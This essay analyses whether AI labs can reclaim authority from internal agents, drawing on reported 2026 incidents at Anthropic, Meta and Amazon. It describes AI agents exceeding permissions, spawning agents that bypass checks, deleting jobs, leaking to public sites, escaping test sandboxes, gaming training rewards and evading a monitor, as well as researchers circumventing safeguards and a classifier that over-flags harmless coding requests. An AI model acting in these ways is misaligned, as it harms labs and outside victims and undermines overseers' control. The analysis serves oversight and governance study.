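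Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is an internal model that appears to be stronger than the best one Anthropic was selling at the time. Anthropic disclosed it even though the law requires the least public information about models that stay inside the company, and a lab could probably hide one legally.

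Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

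If risk is low because agents can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve faster. In the inequality, limited capability keeps both p and L low without any effort by the lab. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's agents have broad access because the company's controls are good enough to justify it.

Jurkovic and colleagues also based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But outsiders have to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

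Access has since improved, because Anthropic has started placing outside evaluators inside the company, as it had planned. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They also got company hardware and desks, and Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The company can still redact non-public information, as it did extensively in METR's November assessment of research speed. METR may disclose any redaction and whether it mattered to the findings.

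A check of this kind burdens a lab, and a lab that accepts it alone may worry about falling behind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot on the risk from agents used inside labs, avoided part of that problem by including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. METR rated real incidents on how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how deceptively it had acted. The redactions left out little that mattered to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked. Four rivals can evidently accept the same scrutiny at once, though any of them could decline next time.

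Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition itself can spread such practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top." When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a control can attract talented staff, and V is smaller than it looks because loosening the control would drive some of them away. This works only if candidates know about the practice, and they can see whether a lab publishes risk reports much more easily than whether its agents need permission to restart a training job.

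### Statements about racing

The heads of the leading labs say openly that they are in a dangerous race. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that labs must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. Amodei also warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

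OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher puts pressure on the lab to delegate, but it doesn't show that the lab has skipped any check to meet it. Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic include $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy internal spending on automating research. Amodei described these as ordinary business decisions that predate his call for a slower pace. The deals and spending are good evidence that Anthropic wants to stay ahead, but they don't show how closely it supervises its agents.

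Anthropic's position on a pause shows how a lab in a race reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in June the company said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic said it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify. It thinks a pause by one lab alone would be easy to carry out but would mostly change who is in the lead.

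This matches the two-lab table, where a lab that keeps the rule alone loses $6 million and is willing to keep it only if it can be sure its rival will too. Verification is the weak point because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a company that secretly continued could gain an advantage. Anthropic's research institute plans to work on verification methods but acknowledges that the arms-control treaties it has in mind took decades to develop.

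By November Anthropic's emphasis had changed. Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He now wants to slow down instead, and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Of these, the speed limits would come closest to legally restricting what labs let their own agents do. They would also bind competitors, so no lab would have to risk losing customers to keep a control.

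Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition between countries. They argue that an accident mostly harms the country where it happens, so a government gains little by tolerating careless companies. That is plausible for a robotaxi or a power plant, but it fits poorly with agents that break into computers over the internet.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that market incentives are driving a dangerous race but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down may be sincere, but a slowdown would also preserve its lead. Readers can account for this by giving more weight to what a lab did to its own disadvantage than to what its chief executive wrote.

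There is some evidence that competition doesn't override every other consideration. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. Both decisions presumably had some downside for the company. But neither concerns the permissions of agents already working inside the company, and Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

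### Controls that labs have loosened

There are many statements about racing but few documented cases of a lab loosening an internal control. Nearly all of those cases come from Anthropic, which publishes the most.

| Case | What loosened | Known reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal services, by May 2026 | Claude routinely has enough access to take a service down | Productivity, and safeguards that Anthropic considers better |
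| Agents on a sensitive cluster | The agents ran without monitoring or permission prompts | Unclear |
| Contractors' chats, May 2025 to April 2026 | Filters against biological weapons, and the logs of what they flagged, were off | A setting meant only for internal use |
| Main safety policy, version 3 | Anthropic no longer promises to slow or stop on its own | Flexibility, according to Amodei |

The first case is the clearest example of a deliberate change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) acknowledges that a year earlier the company would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude that much access. It divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. In its view, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows with the agents' abilities. In the inequality, p has fallen, L has risen and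 V is large because the developers get more done. The normal-technology view would lead one to expect this reasoning, but not that the company would go from refusing this access to granting it routinely in about twelve months. Competition may have made the productivity gain more attractive, but Anthropic doesn't mention it, and a lab with no rivals would also like its engineers to get more done.

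The agents on the sensitive cluster are more troubling. A security blogger's commentary at ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* both draw attention to the episode, which Anthropic itself disclosed. The agents could reach sensitive resources but ran without permission prompts or monitoring, contrary to Anthropic's own advice on bypass mode. Somebody may have been in a hurry or may have configured the cluster badly, and only the hurry would have much to do with competition.

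The contractors' case was clearly an error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access for eleven months, and that outside vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the gap. The inequality doesn't cover a control that a lab loosens without knowing it. Competition could still contribute indirectly if rushed staff make more mistakes and check for them less, but that is hard to show from one case.

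The safety policy is the only one of the four in which the logic of a race is easy to see. A lab that promises to stop unilaterally agrees to accept the worst outcome in the two-lab table. Anthropic withdrew that promise but said it would still stop alongside others. Calvin treats this as a serious retreat. Amodei replies that Anthropic has made many sacrifices for safety in the past year, such as strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. The withdrawn commitment was about when to halt development, which is only distantly related to what an agent may do in its daily work.

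The public record includes a lab that talks as if it is in a race, has widened its agents' access quickly and has made some bad mistakes, but no case in which a lab removed a check on its own agents because a rival had done so. Such cases would be hard to find even if there were many, since the decision might just be one manager telling a team to stop waiting for approvals. The public learned about the unmonitored agents because Anthropic chose to publish the episode. Under the state laws, a less forthcoming lab could have limited anything it said about its internal risks to a confidential summary.

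## Whether a lab can take authority back

Suppose a lab discovers that the agent that repairs its training pipeline and launches its jobs has made some bad repairs. How easily the lab can take back control depends on what it wants to reverse.

| What the lab wants to reverse | In the training-pipeline example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A permission setting | The agent can no longer launch jobs | An administrator and a few seconds |
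| A way of working | Engineers read each repair before it goes live | New habits and time for reading |
| Dependence on the agent's output | Engineers make the repairs themselves | Enough people who understand the pipeline |
| The effects of past actions | The lab removes the damage from models it has trained | Copies from before the damage, or a new training run |

A lab can easily change permission settings because it controls the software that enforces them. Ways of working are harder to change because they depend on many people's daily habits and on scripts and instructions they wrote earlier. Anthropic, for example, had unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions led an agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic found out about them when one deleted a large number of jobs. The company has since added controls that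 would very likely have prevented the bypass, but a rule against such agents would not have removed the old instructions, which everyone had forgotten.

Dependence on agents lasts even longer, because a lab can't restore lost skills or hire experienced engineers by changing a rule. Some effects are permanent. If an agent publishes a secret, the lab can delete the page but can't delete other people's copies.

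### The withdrawal of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 tested how quickly a lab can switch off a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners. On Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had 90 minutes to comply.

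Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including weaker ones, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed that the researchers' finding justified a recall.

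On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic's foreign employees had to stop using the models, but it is less clear whether its American employees did. The company said it had suspended access "for all users", without specifying whether that included them. Nationality was hard to check mainly for customers, since an American employer keeps records of its workers' right to work, so Anthropic could probably have let some staff continue. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, describes confusion and concern inside the company, with many workers still unsure of the reasons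 for the order nearly a week later. That report doesn't show what happened to the work Claude was doing.

It is also uncertain how much the withdrawal hurt Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it now flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the ban lowered the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. These figures don't measure how the withdrawal affected Anthropic's research, which is what matters for its ability to manage without agents.

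The episode is good evidence that a lab can change a setting within hours, even for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is little evidence about dependence, because the models had been public for three days and customers had barely begun to rely on them. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so an engineer who lost Mythos 5 could give the same task to another agent. And if employees already had Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, some of them may have lost very little.

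The withdrawal also wasn't voluntary. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive resisted government requests to pull Fable 5 off the market. A lab that can switch off a model in an evening may still be unwilling to do so unless forced.

The Pentagon, one of Anthropic's customers, had a harder time leaving. It fell out with the company earlier in 2026 over military uses of Claude, and the defense secretary said in June that it had expelled Anthropic three months before. Fortune (2026) reports that by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. This is the department's own figure, given during a public dispute, but it suggests that up to a third of the work still ran on Claude after about three months. The Pentagon was also replacing one company's AI with another's, and giving the work back to people would presumably have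 taken longer.

### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Three actions that auto mode blocked are the best public examples of what Claude agents could damage during ordinary work inside Anthropic. Anthropic published them to promote the feature, so they are probably not representative.

| What Claude tried to do | Could people have undone it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | They could have removed the page, but not copies that others had made |
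| Kill processes across about 2,000 pods and delete training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs | They could have restarted the jobs, losing any progress since the last saved copy |
| Grant full administrative control of a cloud account to meet a request for read-only billing access | They could have revoked the role, but not necessarily everything its holder had done |

The harm from the public upload would have depended on what was in the report and who saw it. Even a few minutes online could have been enough for someone to copy it. Anthropic's classifier is now designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. A person who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

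The damage the deletions could have done depends on how recently the jobs had saved their progress. Suppose the jobs used 500 GPUs at $3 an hour each and had last saved six hours earlier. Restarting them would waste $9,000 of computing. If they had run for a month without saving, the same command would destroy about $1.1 million of work. An engineer who approves such a command, or a classifier that judges it, needs information about when the jobs last saved.

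Of the three cases, the administrator role would be the hardest to fully reverse. The lab could revoke the role quickly, but someone with full control of an account can usually create other accounts, change permissions and switch off logs, so the lab would also have to find out what had happened while the role was active. The request was for permission to read bills, and granting the administrator role would have given far more authority than anyone had decided to give.

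These cases also partly answer a question from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US House. After Anthropic disclosed its summer incidents, the office asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter complained that Anthropic had not answered fully. The blocked actions suggest that at least some internal agents could reach the public internet, a large part of a training cluster and the system that grants cloud permissions. How many agents had such access, and how often, is unknown.

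Anthropic's harm scale also reflects whether people can undo an action. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because a person can fully undo it. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10. An organization could use a scale like this to grant authority, letting agents act freely where people can undo the result and requiring approval elsewhere. But the same action can score low or high depending on the context. Sending code to a private team repository is routine, while sending it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first.

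### What companies restricted after failures

In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reported failures involving internal agents at Meta and Amazon. Meta's agent posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and doing so gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said there was no evidence that anyone had used that access. At Amazon's cloud business, a person gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

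Both cases show that an agent's own settings may matter little once it has acted. Meta could have disabled its agent immediately, but that wouldn't have closed the access that the second employee had opened. Amazon could recover its environment, but its customers had still lost 13 hours. Axios did not report what either company restricted afterwards, for how long, or whether it later restored the agents' authority, so neither case shows how companies respond to failure.

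Anthropic has published much more about its own response. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted it to begin reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had identified three incidents by the next day, and on July 27 it informed the affected organizations it could reach. None of those organizations had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what it paused that summer and what it had restarted by August 31.

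| What Anthropic paused | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests | Briefly | They resumed with stronger isolation and a monitor that can block actions |
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Less than six weeks | They resumed after Anthropic asked partners to adopt new precautions |
| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most resumed; others were waiting for human review or a better classifier |

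(A training environment is a set of tasks, with tools and a scoring method, on which a model practices.)

This is roughly what the normal-technology view predicts. Anthropic withdrew permission after a failure, added safeguards and then restored most of what it had withdrawn. But it did so before it had fully explained the models' behavior. On July 30, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By August 31, it had provisionally identified two alignment problems, and the outside tests had already resumed. On September 9, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task, and that these were more serious instances of both problems than it had previously reported. It had also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks.

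Anthropic could defend this order of events, because better isolation would have prevented the incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. But a lab that restores authority because its containment has improved is relying on the containment rather than on the models' inclinations. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, still behaved in such ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behavior.

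Stopping the tests did not undo their effects. In one case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before the hosting site removed it. In another, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic could help the affected companies repair their systems, but it couldn't make the data private again.

These pauses also affected tests and training more than the agents that write Anthropic's code. The company extended its monitoring across internal agents and started building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These changes added checks to the agents' work but didn't return the work to people.

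A better example of a lab narrowing its agents' access came before the summer's incidents. In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because it was using so many autonomous agents. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features until they met fixed criteria for returning to their earlier work. Most had met the criteria by early summer.

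That reversal is a significant sacrifice for a company in a race, and Anthropic made it without being forced to by a public scandal. But in the same spring, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service. The company was closing some routes to authority while leaving others open, so it is hard to say whether its agents had more or less authority overall by the summer.

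### Taking over the agents' work

A lab that can change its agents' settings and limit their access may still lack people who could do the work if the agents stopped. Anthropic's survey of its staff raised the worry that engineers who rely on Claude will lose the skills they need to check it. Even engineers who keep those skills may face too much unfamiliar code.

Suppose a team used to merge one unit of code a month and spent an eighth of its time reading it. With agents it merges eight units, the increase that Anthropic reports for its typical engineer, and people read two of them. After six months, 36 units remain unread. If the team then decides that a person must understand everything, the time it needs is

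months to catch up = unread code / (code people can read each month − new code each month)

Working full time, the team can read eight units of code a month. It would catch up in four and a half months if the agents were switched off and nobody wrote anything new, or in nine months if the agents continued at half speed. If they continued at full speed, the team would never catch up, because new code would arrive as fast as people could read it.

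This probably exaggerates the problem, since engineers don't need to understand every line to take over a system. They could focus on the parts that handle money, data or training jobs, and some of the unread code will be scripts that nobody needs anymore. They could also restore the version from before the agents took over, which would be quick but would discard six months of work that other systems may now depend on.

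Labs also come to depend on agents to help check what agents have done. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts after Anthropic's incidents. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years. The auto mode classifier and the automated code reviewer are Claude models too. A lab that stopped trusting its agents might therefore lose its main way to find out what they had done.

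A lab could use an older model or a rival's instead, and people could read a sample. None of these is a perfect substitute. An older model from the same lab may share the flaw that caused the concern, and a sample can miss a rare event. When Anthropic tested newly built monitors on the transcripts from its incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

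For the same reason, a lab with excellent people can still have trouble taking authority back if nobody kept a record. Anthropic believes that the agent on the sensitive cluster meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because the agent was running outside the monitoring system. The engineers could see which jobs were gone but couldn't tell whether they had a careless agent or a more serious problem, and each would require different restrictions.

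### Building in a way back

Companies often restrict a tool after it fails, and they can do so without fully understanding it. On the normal-technology view, labs will treat agents the same way, and the obstacles above are engineering problems they can plan for. The best evidence for this view is what Anthropic has already done with training.

In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The company returned to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because flaws were appearing faster than its review system could handle. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated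 them only after they were fixed.

The lab lost little by rolling back because it had saved a copy and somebody noticed the problem early. If staff had missed the behavior for three months, returning to the copy would have meant discarding three months of training. Early detection also depends on people acting on warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary.

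A lab can use the same approach for agents' ordinary work. It can hold deleted files for a week before erasing them, save training jobs often and have agents change a copy of a system before they touch the live one. These measures make some irreversible actions reversible, so the lab can give agents more freedom without taking on much more risk. They don't help with leaked information or preserve anyone's skills.

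A lab can also set permissions to expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes recurrent authorization, along with staged deployment and live monitoring. If an agent's access to a cluster lapsed every 30 days, somebody would have to decide whether to renew it. Without an expiry date, access continues until somebody removes it, and a team that depends on the agent has a strong incentive to put that off. The institute points out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it deployed Mythos Preview's agents more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Regular renewal would let the lab reconsider access in light of what it learned after first granting it.

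Renewal could easily become another prompt that people approve out of habit. It would work better if the lab had to produce specific evidence each time, such as a list of the agent's failures over the past month and the name of an engineer who could take over its job.

Dependence is the hardest part to prevent by design, because preventing it means having people keep doing work that agents do faster. A lab might ask engineers to make one repair in 20 by hand, or rotate them through a team that works without agents. This would be a small sacrifice compared with being unable to recover from a serious failure. But it would look wasteful in any month without a failure, and a lab racing its rivals would be tempted to drop it. The Pentagon has chosen to spread its work across several AI providers, which protects it against the loss of any one of them but doesn't preserve people's ability to do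 the work.

### What would count as a real test

None of the 2026 episodes shows whether a frontier lab could do without its agents. In June, one lab lost two models but kept the rest. That summer, Anthropic paused some tests and training while its coding agents kept working.

To test whether it can take authority back, a lab would need to remove agents from important work, such as maintaining a training pipeline. The test would have to cover every model that could do the job, or the team would switch to another agent. It would also have to last long enough for people to finish the work in progress and face something new, which might take a month for one team. Because taking over a broken system is much harder than maintaining a working one, people would also need to find and repair a fault that an agent had introduced.

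A lab could practice taking authority back from its agents in a drill, without waiting for an accident. It would record how long the agents took to stop, including any still running under old instructions, and how much the work slowed. It would also record which parts of the system nobody on the team could explain, and whether any damage from the agents' earlier actions remained. Outside evaluators with access to the lab's systems, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could check the results.

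A company that loses a useful tool should expect to get less done, so slower work alone wouldn't count against the normal-technology view. The view would look doubtful if people couldn't keep the pipeline running, or if managers restored the agents' access after a few days, before anyone had found the fault, because the team was falling behind. If the engineers made the repair themselves and the agents returned with narrower permissions, that would be strong evidence that the lab could still take back authority over that kind of work.

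A drill tests a lab's ability to take back authority better than its willingness, because everyone knows when the drill will end. The best evidence of willingness would be what a lab did after finding a serious fault in its most useful internal agent, if nobody had ordered it to stop using the agent and it knew that its rivals were still using theirs.
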